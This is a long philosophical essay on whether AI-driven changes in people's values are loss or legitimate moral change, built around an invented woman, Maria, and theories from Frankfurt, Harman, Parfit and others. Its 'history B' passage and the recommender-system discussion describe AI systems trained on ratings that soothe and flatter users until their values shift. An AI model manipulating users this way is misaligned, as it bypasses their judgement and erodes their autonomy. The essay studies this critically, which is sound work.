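# When AI changes human values: loss or legitimate moral change

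## The question and the terms it needs

AI-driven value change is a change in what people consider important that would not have happened, or would have happened differently, without AI systems. For example, someone may grow less patriotic after months of arguing with a chatbot, or come to care about fame after years of watching recommended videos. The people of a town may stop expecting handwritten condolences once software writes most condolence messages.

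Philosophers studied changes of this kind long before chatbots existed. They now also concern AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) calls it futile to build AI that satisfies human preferences unless the builders acknowledge that the AI can change those preferences. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, sets out two requirements: AI systems should not cause value change illegitimately, and they should not prevent legitimate value change. An assistant that shielded its user from every unsettling argument would fail the second requirement.

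The subject is hard because people often approve of how their values have changed. We need a standard to distinguish corruption from progress, and both from a free choice that is nobody else's business, but it is not obvious where that standard could come from.

### An invented case

Suppose a woman called Maria believes that adult children owe their ageing parents care in person. She cooks for hers, drives them to the doctor and visits most days. She also talks every day with an AI assistant, a conversational program built on a large language model, about work, money, sleep and often her parents. After two years, she thinks that paid carers and care machines are as good as care from children, and she visits every other Sunday. When a friend asks about the change, she thinks it over carefully and says she is glad of it. If someone had shown her this future two years earlier, she would have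 been ashamed of it.

Before anyone can judge what happened to Maria, it helps to be clear about what exactly changed.

A value is a lasting standard by which a person judges what matters. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) describes values as goals that hold across situations and whose importance is always relative to that of other values. An attitude, by contrast, concerns one particular object. Maria's values have therefore changed if her duty to her parents now ranks below her rest or her career, even if she still believes in that duty. The paper also distinguishes a person's hierarchy of values, which usually changes over years, from the priorities active in a single judgement. In its experiment, a chat of at most ten minutes could shift these priorities, but the shift had mostly reversed by the next task. Such a brief shift is not yet a change of values,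 but Maria's case looks much more like one, since it involves two years of visits that she no longer thinks she owes.

Changing a belief about facts is different from changing a value, and Maria's new opinion that paid care "is as good" could reflect either. If she only ever wanted her parents to be clean, safe and cheerful, and then learned that professionals manage this as well as she does, she changed a belief and kept her value. But the case stipulates that at the start Maria would have said she owed her parents the visits even if a carer did every measurable thing equally well, and that at the end she would no longer say so.

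Values also need to be distinguished from wants. In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) separates valuing something from merely desiring it. A squash player on his way to a humiliating defeat feels the urge to smash his racquet into his opponent's face, but sees nothing to be said for doing it. In milder cases, a person values what she desires, but less than the strength of her desire would suggest. Watson adds that the *content* of a want doesn't show whether it rests on a value. That depends on where the want comes from and what part it plays among the person's other ends. He compares a celibate, who thinks he is giving up something of value for a life worth more, with a man who sees his sexual inclinations as the devil's work and so believes he loses nothing of value by abstaining.

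This gives a fairly good test of whether Maria's values have changed. On a wet Sunday two years ago, she may have badly wanted to stay at home. If she had only given in to tiredness more often since then, she would have the same values but worse habits, and she would still see each missed visit as a failure. Instead, she now misses a visit without feeling that anything is wrong.

People also have desires about their desires. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt built a theory of free will on this fact, and Sider, in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, defines its terms. A first-order desire is a desire to do a certain thing. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire. A second-order volition is the wish that a particular desire be the one that moves one to act. The old Maria wanted to stay at home but wished that this desire would not move her to act. Franklin and colleagues call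 preferences about preferences meta-preferences. They add a further kind, preference-change preferences, which are about *how* a person's preferences form, whatever they turn out to be. Maria, for instance, might have wanted never to form a moral view because someone flattered her.

Two years of conversation can also change these higher-order wants, so they may not be a reliable standard for judging changes in lower-order ones. Maria may now be content to be someone who wants to stay at home, and she may have stopped minding the flattery.

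### A judge who changes along with the case

A person can check a change of belief against the facts and a change of wants against her values, but there is no obvious further standard for checking a change of values. By her old values, Maria has let her parents down, and by her new ones she has given up a burden that nobody needed her to carry. Neither set of values is a neutral standard, because the change being judged is from one to the other.

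Two terms distinguish the sides of this debate. *Prior approval* is the person's acceptance of a change, or of the process leading to it, before it happens. Maria might happily have agreed to the process, talking about her parents with an assistant every evening, but rejected the change it led to. *Later approval* is the changed person's own judgement that the change was good. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, points out that being glad in this sense means preferring what happened to what would have happened otherwise. It isn't a feeling of happiness, so Maria can be glad she changed and still be sad on the drive home.

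One of Harman's examples shows how a change in a person can lead her to approve of that change. Someone is thinking of joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. She does not mind being lazy now, and she rather likes her habit of challenging authority. Service would make her tougher and more respectful, and it would also make her value both traits. She can therefore predict with some confidence that she will be glad she joined. Harman argues that this prediction is not a good reason to enlist, though it looks like one.

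A *self-certifying change* also alters the standards by which the person will judge it, so that the change meets those standards. In another of Harman's cases, a drug warps a person's perceptions so badly that she makes terrible choices, suffers serious harm and is delighted throughout. Her later approval is worthless because she has her facts wrong, and one can say so without taking sides between her old and new values. The recruit, by contrast, has no facts wrong, and Maria may not either.

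A change of values is self-certifying when the person approves of it by a standard acquired through the change. The term is not a criticism, since it applies to good and bad changes alike. A man who outgrows his contempt for foreigners approves of his change in this way, and so does a man who joins a cult. Because we would expect approval in both cases, it is not evidence that the change was good. Using the earlier standard doesn't help much either, because almost any large change of values will look like a mistake by that standard, even an improvement. Some changes are not self-certifying. For example, people become ambitious and dislike what ambition has made of them.

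### Three questions that people run together

Someone who calls Maria's change "bad" could mean any of three things.

She could mean that the new values are worse. That depends on what adult children owe their parents, and the answer would be the same if Maria had never used a computer. Her parents have a stake in it too, and they may not approve of the new values even if Maria does. Here, *moral progress* means a change to values that are better by some standard other than the approval of the people who hold them.

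Or she could mean that the change came about in an unacceptable way. A *legitimate change* is a value change that comes about in an acceptable way, whatever one thinks of the new value. Either complaint can be true without the other. A chemical secretly added to the water supply might cure a town of its racial hatred, and most people would welcome the new values but be appalled at the method. Honest and patient argument can lead someone to a worse view. Franklin and colleagues similarly distinguish preference change in general from permissible preference change and from outright manipulation. On their account, a person can be perfectly happy with a preference that is still objectionable because of how she got it.

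Finally, she could mean that Maria is worse off. Maria sleeps better and no longer feels guilty, but she has perhaps also lost a few hundred afternoons with two people who will not be there much longer. Someone can be better off with worse values, as a landlord may be happier once he stops caring about his tenants. And if a good life means getting what one wants or values, the answer depends on whether Maria's old wants or her new ones count, which raises the puzzle about the judge again.

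The three are hard to keep apart in practice. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI systems, includes criteria for when an AI has distorted a user's value judgements. A user counts as having genuinely learned something moral if she reflects on the AI's perspective, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the new view authentically represents her values, even if her position has changed. This rule combines the manner of the change, which includes reflection, with later approval, which includes the feeling of authenticity. It is sensible for sorting transcripts, which contain little else to go on, but Maria would pass it whatever her assistant's makers had trained it to do. The criteria also require that the distortion stem from the AI's influence within the interaction under review, so they might miss a drift spread over seven hundred evenings.

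### How AI systems reach people's values

One way AI can change people's values is through deliberate persuasion, when a company, government or campaigner sets up a system to move people towards some view. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short conversations with a persuasive chatbot can shift moral judgements in this way. But persuasion includes methods as different as presenting someone with evidence and exploiting their loneliness.

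AI can also change people's preferences without anyone intending it. Developers often train a system to please its users, which makes any behavior that earns good ratings more frequent. That can include changing users so that they are easier to please, if doing so raises ratings. Franklin and colleagues describe an older version of this in recommender systems, the programs that choose what a platform shows next. Designers build these systems to increase clicks and time spent. The recommendations alter what people do, which gradually alters what they like, and their new preferences then shape the next recommendations.

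The slowest way AI can change values is through the surrounding culture. Nickel (2025), in *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change*, starts from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's account, now more than five decades old, of how a society's values change and how technology contributes. People may adopt or abandon a value, or its distribution across the society may change. An AI system could contribute to any of these changes without arguing for anything. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), for example, the share of participants who favoured an AI for discussing personal issues rose from 31.6 to 43.2 per cent after a month of daily personal conversations with one. This is a preference and not yet a value. But if enough people acquire it, their children may grow up with a different idea of what friends are for, and this would affect even people who never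 used an assistant.

### Three histories with one ending

Nothing so far settles how Maria came to change. Suppose three possible histories all end with exactly the same values, the same alternate Sundays and the same gladness on reflection.

In **history A**, Maria was persuaded in the most respectable way, by true information and arguments she could check. When she asked about care, the assistant told her how the local services performed and what the job involves, and gave her the best reasons it could find on both sides of what children owe their parents. She looked up much of this, argued back, and slowly changed her mind. If anyone hoped she would change, they used no other means to influence her.

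In **history B**, the company behind the assistant trained it on Maria's satisfaction ratings. Talking about her parents made her feel guilty, and she gave higher ratings to conversations that eased the guilt. Over two years, the assistant gave more replies that eased her guilt and fewer that made her uncomfortable. It could have done this without telling her anything false. No one at the company wanted her to visit her parents less, or knew that she had parents.

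In **history C**, nobody set out to change Maria, and no training signal influenced her. Assistants and care machines became ordinary, and everyone around her changed: her brother, her colleagues, and the neighbours who used to ask after her mother. Maria changed with them, but she could not name a conversation or a week in which it happened.

Real lives will usually mix the three, and an outsider often couldn't tell which one predominated. Separating them is still useful. Because they end identically, anyone who considers only Maria as she now is, or only the content of her new values, has to judge A, B and C the same way. Anyone who feels that B is worse than A is relying on something else. C raises a different difficulty because no one in it is to blame, yet Maria and her parents may have lost the same things as in B.

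Six positions compete to supply the standard.

1. Later approval settles the matter, so if Maria has thought about her change and is glad of it, nobody else is entitled to call it a loss.
2. The values she held before the change decide, and what counts is whether the earlier Maria accepted the change, or at least the process that led to it.
3. Neither the earlier nor the later Maria has the last word, which belongs to the approval she would give if she were fully informed and thinking well.
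4. The way the change came about decides, which makes the difference between checking an argument and having one's guilt soothed the central fact of the case.
5. Some values are better than others whoever approves of them, so there is no avoiding the question of what adult children really owe their parents.
6. Power over the change decides: who was in a position to steer Maria's values, and whether she and the people around her can still contest the result or undo it.

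## The view that approval after the change settles it

Maria is the one who lives by her new values, so the simplest proposal is to ask her and take her answer as final.

Besides its simplicity, the view has in its favor that Maria now knows what a Sunday without the drive is like, and whether her new calm is real. Two years ago she could only imagine this, and she may have imagined it badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* defines a transformative experience as one that teaches a person something she could only learn by going through it, and that also changes her core preferences or her goals in life. Falling in love is the standard example. If Maria's two years were at all like that, her earlier self was in a poor position to judge them.

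Overruling Maria would also be ugly, because someone would have to tell a contented adult that her considered opinion of her own life doesn't count, and replace it with someone else's, perhaps her brother's or a regulator's. Philosophers call overriding a person's judgement for her own good paternalism. And anyone who wanted to restore what Maria had lost would have to talk her back into a guilt she no longer feels, against her present wishes, which looks a lot like what critics accuse the assistant of doing.

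The economist Robin Hanson applies the same thought to whole generations. Descendants have always had different values from their ancestors, and nobody has given the ancestors a veto. A farmer from 1750 would probably be appalled by a modern city, but its residents don't feel they need his permission. If AI systems change what our grandchildren care about, we will be in the farmer's position.

This is a good argument against giving ancestors a veto, but a weaker one for letting descendants decide. We usually dismiss the farmer's opinion about beating servants because we think he was wrong, and we would still think so if our grandchildren revived the practice and approved of it. A defender can answer that we, like every generation, judge him by the standards of our own time, and that no one can judge from outside all generations. If so, descendants have no better claim to decide than their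 ancestors.

### A will of one's own, wherever it came from

The best-known philosophical support for the view is Frankfurt's account of free will in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). It rests on second-order volitions, people's wishes about which of their desires should move them. Frankfurt explains their importance by comparing three drug addicts with the same irresistible craving.

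Frankfurt describes three drug addicts. The first hates his addiction and fights it, but always fails. He wants his desire to abstain to win, so when the craving wins he can sensibly say that a force other than his own moved him. The second, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires wins. He may plan cleverly to get the drug, but he never asks whether he wants to be someone who seeks it. The third is delighted to be an addict and would try to revive the craving if it faded. This willing addict does not have a free will, because the craving would move him whether he liked it or not. But Frankfurt holds that he takes the drug freely, because by wanting the craving to move him he has made it his own.

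Frankfurt's account does not depend on how the craving began. In a footnote, he imagines that someone else deliberately made the willing addict an addict. He thinks both may be fully responsible for the drug-taking, just as two people who flick separate switches for the same lamp at the same moment are each fully responsible for the light.

An obvious worry is that if wanting to want something makes the want mine, something must also make that second-order volition mine. Frankfurt allows that a person could keep forming higher-order wants indefinitely, but he thinks she can stop without being arbitrary. Someone who wants, without reservation, to be moved by her desire to work has made a commitment that "resounds" through all the higher orders, and no further question arises for her. Maria might say she has made the same kind of commitment about her Sundays. A critic will reply that two years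 of soothing conversation could also produce a commitment without reservations.

Cyr (2018), in *Carving a Life from Legacy*, illustrates this criticism with a case adapted from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Beth is an exceptionally sweet person who worked for years to become one. One night a team of psychologists erases her values and implants those of Chuck, who has trained himself to enjoy cruelty without qualms. Beth wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George. The desire surprises her, but on reflection she finds it fits her values perfectly. She kills him and wholeheartedly endorses doing so. The act is her own by Frankfurt's conditions.

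He accepted this. In a later passage that Cyr quotes, he writes that if a manipulator gives someone an entirely new character, she is morally responsible for what that character leads her to do. His reason is that we are "inevitably fashioned and sustained, after all, by circumstances over which we have no ...".

Cyr turns this remark into an argument. Suppose a person could act freely only if she had earlier controlled the character she acts from. To have exercised that control freely, she would have needed control over her character earlier still, and so on back before her birth. Nobody meets this condition. So if anyone is ever free, people must be able to act freely from a character they did not choose, as children presumably do when they first act freely. In that case, Beth can too. Requiring people to know where their values came from would not distinguish Beth from ordinary people,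 who mostly don't know this either.

The argument shows that Maria's new values can be her own and that she is responsible for what she does because of them, but not that the change was acceptable. Beth may well be responsible for George's death, yet what the psychologists did to her was monstrous. Defenders of later approval must also claim that once values truly belong to someone, nobody can complain about them on her behalf, though George can still complain on his own behalf. That claim is plausible for Maria but very hard to believe for Beth.

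Cyr offers a way to soften this view. He thinks freedom comes in degrees, like a tennis player's control over her serve, and that manipulated people are less free because they had less control over what they became. A defender of the view could use this to rank history B, which involved training on satisfaction ratings, below history A, which involved checkable arguments. But she would then be admitting that how a change came about matters, which is the starting premise of historical accounts of autonomy.

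### The fox and the contented servant

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour and is then content without them. Philosophers call this an *adaptive preference*, one that someone forms by adjusting her wants to what is available or permitted. Jon Elster argued that such preferences are not autonomous, and *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010) recounts that several other philosophers have followed him.

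People do what the fox does. A servant who has never had the chance to go to school may say, sincerely, that school is not for people like her. If her approval settles the matter, she has lost nothing, and the easiest way to remedy any deprivation is to let people get used to it. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum make a separate objection, based on what such people lack rather than on whether their preferences are their own.

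Donald Bruckner, in *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009), argues that many of the preferences other philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. A runner whose knee gives out at forty, for example, may come to love swimming. We would admire her for it, and it would be odd to tell her that this love is not really hers because she can no longer run. Bruckner separates the good cases from the bad ones by whether the person endorses the preference on reflection. This test helps those who think approval after the change settles the matter. The swimmer passes because she knows exactly why she took up swimming and is still glad. The fox in the fable would presumably fail, because he would not endorse his opinion of the grapes if he noticed where it came from.

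The servant is a harder case, because a thorough enough upbringing could give her reflective endorsement too, and she might explain lucidly why she never wanted to read. The defender can reply that outsiders have often misjudged whose contentment to believe. Harman notes that the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes rejects the label "adaptive" for deaf people who are glad to be deaf, because it implies they are mistaken about their own lives. The defender can also say that whoever kept the servant out of school wronged her at the time, whatever she thinks now. I find the first reply persuasive. The second is also true, but it relies on a standard other than her approval.

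Maria's situation is not much like the fox's. She has a car and free Sundays, and could visit her parents whenever she liked.

### Glad either way

Policymakers use a version of this view. A nudge is a way of presenting options that steers people without forbidding anything, such as enrolling employees in a pension unless they opt out. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudges with the economist Richard Thaler, asks whether they make choosers better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein and Paul (2024), in *Freedom, Transformative Experiences, Law, and Testimony*, connect this criterion with the liberal political tradition because the criterion defers to the chooser's own judgement. Applying it can be a way to respect people, and also to promote their welfare if they are uniquely placed to know whether a choice made them better off.

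The test works well when preferences are stable. An employee who always meant to save but kept forgetting will thank her employer for the pension. But Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, find that the test gives no single answer for transformative choices, because people might be happy with whichever option they chose.

The same problem arises whenever a nudge creates the preference by which people will judge it. Suppose one town gives every new pensioner an AI companion by default, and a neighbouring town gives each one a weekly human visitor. After a year, most people in each town prefer what they got. Both policies pass the test, so a third town can't use it to decide which to adopt. The same applies to Maria. If an assistant had praised her devotion every evening, she might still visit most days and be just as glad, in which case her approval afterwards would be no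 reason to favour one change over the other.

A defender of this view can reply that approval was only meant to rule out changes that people regret, so if both changes pass that test, both are fine. Paul and Sunstein suggest that welfare might break the tie, despite serious doubts about whether such different lives can be compared on one scale. But anyone who uses welfare to break the tie is no longer relying on approval.

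### Why reasonable gladness can follow a mistake

Harman's argument is a problem for the view that later approval settles the matter, because it describes a choice that the person would later approve of but that is still a mistake. Harman might reason that she should work on her paper tonight instead of going to a film, because she'll be glad tomorrow that she did. A fourteen-year-old could reason in the same way that she should have a baby now, because she'll love it and be glad she had it. The second inference seems terrible, even though it has the same form as the first, which seems fine.

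Harman denies that the young mother's gladness is some sort of delusion. The mother may see clearly that her life would have gone better if she had waited. But she loves her child, who would not exist if she had. Harman calls her preference for what actually happened "utterly reasonable".

So the error must lie in inferring that a person should choose something now because she will be glad of it later. Harman calls the principle that would justify this inference Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably believes that she will later reasonably prefer it and that she will not then be in a worse position to judge the facts or their value.

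A similar principle for beliefs has some appeal. If I know that tomorrow, on evidence at least as good as I have now, I will believe it rained last night, I should probably believe it already, since my later self is a kind of expert. But beliefs are supposed to be true, and whether it rained doesn't depend on whom I love. Reasonable preferences, however, do depend on a person's attachments and character. The mother's love makes her preference reasonable, and the girl does not yet have that love. Harman concludes that the same preference would be unreasonable for the girl now, and that Reflection for Desires is therefore false.

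In Harman's other main example, parents who decline a cochlear implant for their deaf baby will come to love the deaf adult he becomes, and will reasonably be glad of their decision. Harman thinks they should choose the implant anyway, though she admits this is controversial, and many deaf advocates reject it. Her case against Reflection for Desires doesn't need this example, since the example of the fourteen-year-old mother is enough. But she also concludes that one can reasonably prefer an outcome that is worse in every way one should care about. The fourteen-year-old's example can't support that bolder conclusion, because her child is better off existing, so it depends on the disputed implant example.

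In the example of the paper, an evening of work really was the better choice. That explains both why she should work and why she would be glad afterwards, so her predicted gladness was a sign that working was better. Harman lists several cases in which gladness is not such a sign. It may be unreasonable, rest on misleading evidence, come from love for someone, or come from an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. The last fits Maria rather well, if she can no longer imagine minding a missed Sunday.

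Harman's fourteen-year-old will also be glad if she waits, because she will have a different child in her twenties and love him. Being glad either way doesn't make both choices reasonable. Having a baby at fourteen is still unreasonable, and an ordinary fourteen-year-old can see that. Choosing whatever would make her *more* glad doesn't work either. Harman imagines a mother of four who is barely coping and knows that a fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. She would be passionately glad of the child if she had it, but only mildly glad of her prudence if she didn't.

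Defenders of later approval have three replies. One is that Harman's examples depend on love for a particular person, and Maria has nobody new to love. The philosopher Philip Pettit raised a version of this worry, and Harman answers that once the general principle has failed, we have no reason to trust it in the remaining cases. Her answer is a little hasty, since a principle with exceptions can still be useful. But she also argues that changes of character alone can alter what is reasonable to prefer, and Maria's character did change.

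Another reply is that Harman is writing about people who have yet to choose, whereas Maria has already changed. This is correct, and the argument doesn't show that Maria is unreasonable to be glad now. But her gladness doesn't settle whether the change was a loss. If people can reasonably be glad after a mistake, Maria can be right to be glad and still have lost something. And the company in history B had yet to choose, so it could not have justified its training by predicting that Maria would be pleased.

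The most consistent reply is that approval *makes* a change good, whereas Harman treats it as at most a sign that the change was good. Harman notes that if a person's well-being consists in having her desires satisfied, as some theories hold, later satisfaction could be what makes a choice right. A defender of this reply no longer has to explain how approval is connected to anything else. But she has to accept that the servant with no schooling has lost nothing if her wants are few enough, and that both possible Marias turned out equally well.

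### The verdict on Maria

On this view, histories A, B and C are all acceptable because Maria ends up the same woman in each, equally glad on reflection, and only her gladness counts. The company in history B may have been careless, and her parents may have a complaint of their own, but Maria herself has not suffered a loss. The verdict would be different if she had stopped visiting and hated what she had become.

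In History B, Maria may not have known how the company trained her assistant. A defender of this view could require that she still approve after finding out. If she found out and didn't mind, the verdict would be the same. If she would feel used, the defender has to choose between the approval she actually gives and the approval she would give if she knew more. Only her actual approval counts under this view.

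## The view that the values held before the change decide

Two years ago Maria would have been ashamed to learn how rarely she now visits her parents. On this view, the change in her values was a loss because it was a loss by the values she held then.

The case for the view starts with people deciding whether to allow a change in values. Suppose a town council is considering handing out AI assistants that will probably make residents care less about their ageing parents. The councillors can't defer to the values residents will hold in ten years, because those depend on how the council votes. They can only weigh the proposal by what they care about now. If they care about old people having their children's company, then a future with less of it is worse, even if nobody in it minds.

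That last step relies on a difference between values and many ordinary wants. Someone who likes coffee but expects to stop liking it next year has no reason to stockpile beans, since coffee matters to her only while she likes it. Maria wanted her parents not to be lonely whether or not she went on caring about it, so she would not have been relieved to hear that she would soon stop caring.

But Maria can also follow the advice "judge by the values you have" today, and she would conclude that all is well. Anyone who wants her *earlier* values to decide needs a reason to prefer them. The best reason is probably that the assistant had not yet influenced them, so they give her an independent way to judge its influence, even if they are no wiser than her new ones.

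### The young Russian and his wife

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that ideals fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife consents to revoke it, and he makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist and regard the man who asks only as "his corrupted later self". In middle age, he asks her to revoke the document.

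Normally the person to whom we made a promise can release us from it. One exception is when a smoker makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes. The friend can ignore his later begging, because addiction clouds judgement. But Parfit stipulates that the wife doesn't think anything has clouded her husband's judgement. Ruling out a later release in the promise itself doesn't prevent one either. A general who orders his troops to attack at dawn, and to disregard any later contrary order, can still call off the attack. So if the wife thinks her husband can't release her, she must think that he is in some sense not the man to whom she made the promise.

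Parfit can make sense of this because he thinks a person's survival consists in physical and psychological connections over time, and the psychological ones can be stronger or weaker. When they become weak enough, it can be natural to speak of an earlier and a later self. Similarly, he says that a ninety-year-old Nobel Peace Prize winner who confesses to injuring a policeman in a drunken brawl at twenty may no longer deserve to be punished for it.

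Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that if the middle-aged husband is a different self, the estates are that self's inheritance, and the young man had no right to give them away. By Parfit's principle, one self's promise can't bind another. Beck adds that the wife has presumably changed over twenty years too, so the promise may no longer bind her. And if her young husband has in effect died, she is his widow, not the wife whose consent the document requires. The husband also still has many of his memories, traits and projects, so he keeps some right to release her.

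Beck's complications create a dilemma for anyone who thinks the earlier values should decide. If the old and new Maria are the same person, she can withdraw her old commitments, as people of sound mind generally can. If they are two people, the old Maria had no right to decide how the new one spends her Sundays.

### A million dollars a pill

In another thought experiment, from *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Alexander (2012) imagines someone offering Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that will turn him into an unstoppable murderer. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want people to die. The view is most convincing here, because even if the murderer had no regrets, that would not comfort Gandhi or anyone else.

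Gandhi is then offered a million dollars to take a pill that makes him only one per cent less reluctant to kill. He accepts, because he would still be very much a pacifist and could give the money to charity. On reflection, he might be willing to take five such pills and no more. But by the time he decides about the sixth, he has taken five and cares a little less about pacifism. If each successive Gandhi is comfortable with becoming five per cent more murderous, he will keep taking pills until he is killing people in the streets of Delhi.

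Gandhi approved of each pill before he took it, but before the first pill he would have been horrified by the man he was after the last. So when values change in small steps, it matters which earlier self we ask. Maria's values changed over about seven hundred evenings. She would have agreed to any one of those conversations, rightly expecting it to leave her much as she was, so a company could have asked for her consent every evening and received it every time.

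Alexander proposes that Gandhi set a limit at the start and make it hard to move. Gandhi might give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth pill. Maria could have asked her brother to confront her if she ever visited less than twice a week.

But good changes also happen in small steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that neither coffee with a new acquaintance nor the dinner that follows transforms anyone, yet after decades together people find they have changed in ways they could never have imagined. Someone who resolved early on to protect her independence might have missed a happy marriage.

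### Fences around the wrong values

A slaveholder can also set limits on how his values may change. Suppose talking to a Quaker neighbour makes him slightly less comfortable with slavery every week. If he sees where this is heading, he will stop the visits, and by his present values he will be right to do so. Or suppose Parfit's young Russian had instead made his wife promise never to let him free his serfs, and in middle age he came to pity them. Few readers would want her to keep that promise. Much of our sympathy for the original young man probably comes from our sympathy for the peasants.

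One reply is that the slaveholder ought to change according to our values, but that gives us no reason to think our resistance to change is better founded than his. Another reply is that his deeper commitments, perhaps his religious ones, already implied that slavery was wrong, and he would have seen this if he had thought them through. That may be true, but it appeals to the values he would have reached by thinking well rather than the ones he held.

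Perhaps we resist changes in our values merely because we are used to the values we have. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) propose a way to check for status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is the existing one. They cite a survey of electricity customers in California, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. The customers were asked to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. Of those with the more reliable service, 60.2 per cent preferred what they had, and only 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. But 58.3 per cent of that other group preferred to keep the less reliable service.

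Bostrom and Ord's test applies to anything that can vary by degrees. Someone who thinks that both an increase and a decrease would be bad should explain why the present level happens to be the best one nearby, since few levels are. Their main example is human intelligence, but the test also applies to people's sense of duty to their parents. Someone who fears that AI will weaken it should say whether she would welcome something that strengthened it, so that more people gave up their careers to nurse their parents. She may have good reason to oppose both changes. Bostrom and Ord accept that the harm done by a transition can justify leaving things alone, and many of today's parents have made no other plans for old age because they expected their children to help.

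Their second test takes such costs into account. Suppose long working hours begin to weaken this sense of duty, and a town's schools teach children enough about caring for parents to offset the effect. Years later, working hours fall, and the sense of duty will rise above its old level unless someone intervenes. If it would be absurd for the schools to start teaching children to care less, the old level was probably not the best one.

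The first test also has a more fundamental answer. It would be a coincidence if human intelligence were at its best level, but our values look best to us because we use them to judge the alternatives. So preferring them needn't be a bias. But people with any other values could say the same, so this preference is no evidence that our values are best.

### Judging a life one hasn't lived

Defenders of later approval also object that the earlier self may know too little to judge. This objection draws on the philosopher L. A. Paul's 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. Her main example is becoming a parent. Another, given in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, is the durian fruit. Other people can tell you that it smells like dead rats, but until you taste it you don't know what the taste is like or how much you will value it.

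The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies. Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling has at least some evidence of what parenthood is like. Paul answers that such a person may already have had the transformative experience. Amy Kind thinks these experiences are only harder to imagine than others, so someone with a good enough imagination could start from babysitting and gradually imagine parenthood. Nomy Arpaly blames the difficulty on our poor imaginations and our habit of disbelieving people who know better, as when a family doesn't believe what a depressed relative says about her depression.

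Even if Paul is right, her argument does little to discredit the old Maria. Two years ago Maria could not have known what her free Sundays would feel like, but she knew that her parents would see less of her, and she minded that. Ignorance of an experience matters most when what someone values is the experience itself, and Maria's value concerned what she owed her parents. Similarly, Gandhi doesn't need to know what murder is like to refuse the stronger pill.

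### The harm of keeping people as they are

Nora Ammann, who wrote the Alignment Forum series on the value change problem, argues that preventing legitimate value change can itself be a moral harm. She counts a change as legitimate, roughly, when people determine it for themselves. A society that kept people away from any pursuit that might lead them to care about something new would be authoritarian even if it satisfied all their present wants, because it would exercise arbitrary power over them and stop them from shaping their own lives. She also draws on John Stuart Mill to argue that because people have often been wrong about what matters, they should act on their best current understanding but protect their ability to revise it.

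Ammann's argument supports a freedom to change, though it doesn't show that any particular change is good. It is still a serious problem for anyone who thinks AI should simply serve the values people already have. She takes the idea of "value collapse" from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. When a school measures education by grades, students and teachers focus on what grades measure and notice curiosity and wisdom less. Because they have stopped looking for these things, they are less likely to discover that anything is missing.

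An AI assistant could do something similar to one person. Ammann imagines George, who asks his assistant to suggest a new hobby. If the assistant considers only the values it thinks he already has, it may never suggest anything he would have to learn to love. This would harm George by keeping his values exactly as they were. On a large enough scale, the result could be *lock-in*, in which one set of values becomes so fixed that later correction is very unlikely.

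A strict defender of present values could answer that our ultimate ends are the values we don't want to change, and that what we call growth is only finding better ways to achieve them. But people often can't tell which of their values are ends. A young man who values hard work may not know whether he values it for its own sake or because it earns his father's respect, and he may need to change for a while before he finds out.

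### Agreeing to the process

Most of these objections target a version of the view that gives the earlier person a veto over the outcome. A more plausible version requires only that she would have accepted the process. People often agree to a process without knowing how it will change them, for example when they go to university or marry someone of a different faith.

The philosopher Agnes Callard calls one way of doing this *aspiration*, which means acting on a partial grasp of a value that one hopes to acquire. A student might take a class on classical music because she senses something in it to love, although for now it mostly puts her to sleep. She can't yet give a music lover's reasons, and she knows that her own are incomplete. This partly answers Paul, because the student isn't choosing blindly. But it gives only limited support to the authority of earlier values, since the student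 defers to the person she hopes to become. Maria's change wasn't aspiration, because she never set out to learn to value paid care.

Franklin and colleagues appeal to people's preferences about how their preferences form, which is a less demanding standard than aspiration. They think we have strong reason to want influences on us to be free of manipulation, to serve our interests and to help us towards our own goals. They cite the philosopher Ben Colburn's argument that hidden influence interferes with autonomy because people unaware of it can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preferences. On this account, manipulation and deliberately induced addiction are unacceptable, but learning and deliberate work on one's own character are acceptable.

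Franklin and colleagues distinguish only loosely between preference change, permissible change and manipulation. One reasonable reading is that a change is permissible if it comes about in a way the person accepts, and manipulative if someone causes it by bypassing her judgement. Some changes are neither, such as those that come from living in a new neighbourhood.

Ashton and Franklin (2022) turn this into a practical proposal in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. A recommender system that understood how an item would change a user's preferences could ask for her consent before showing it, a little like film ratings that warn people about content. Ashton and Franklin don't want to prevent every such change, because users welcome some of them. One of the two researchers, for example, dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't.

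This proposal requires the system to predict its effect, and in history B, where the company trained the assistant on Maria's satisfaction ratings, nobody knew what that effect would be. It is also hard to judge a process without considering its outcome. Parfit's young Russian expects only to inherit some land and grow older. Neither process is sinister, but he objects because he knows where they may lead. If his objection counts, he again has a veto over outcomes. If it doesn't, we need a way to decide which objections to a process count, and we can't get one from his preferences alone.

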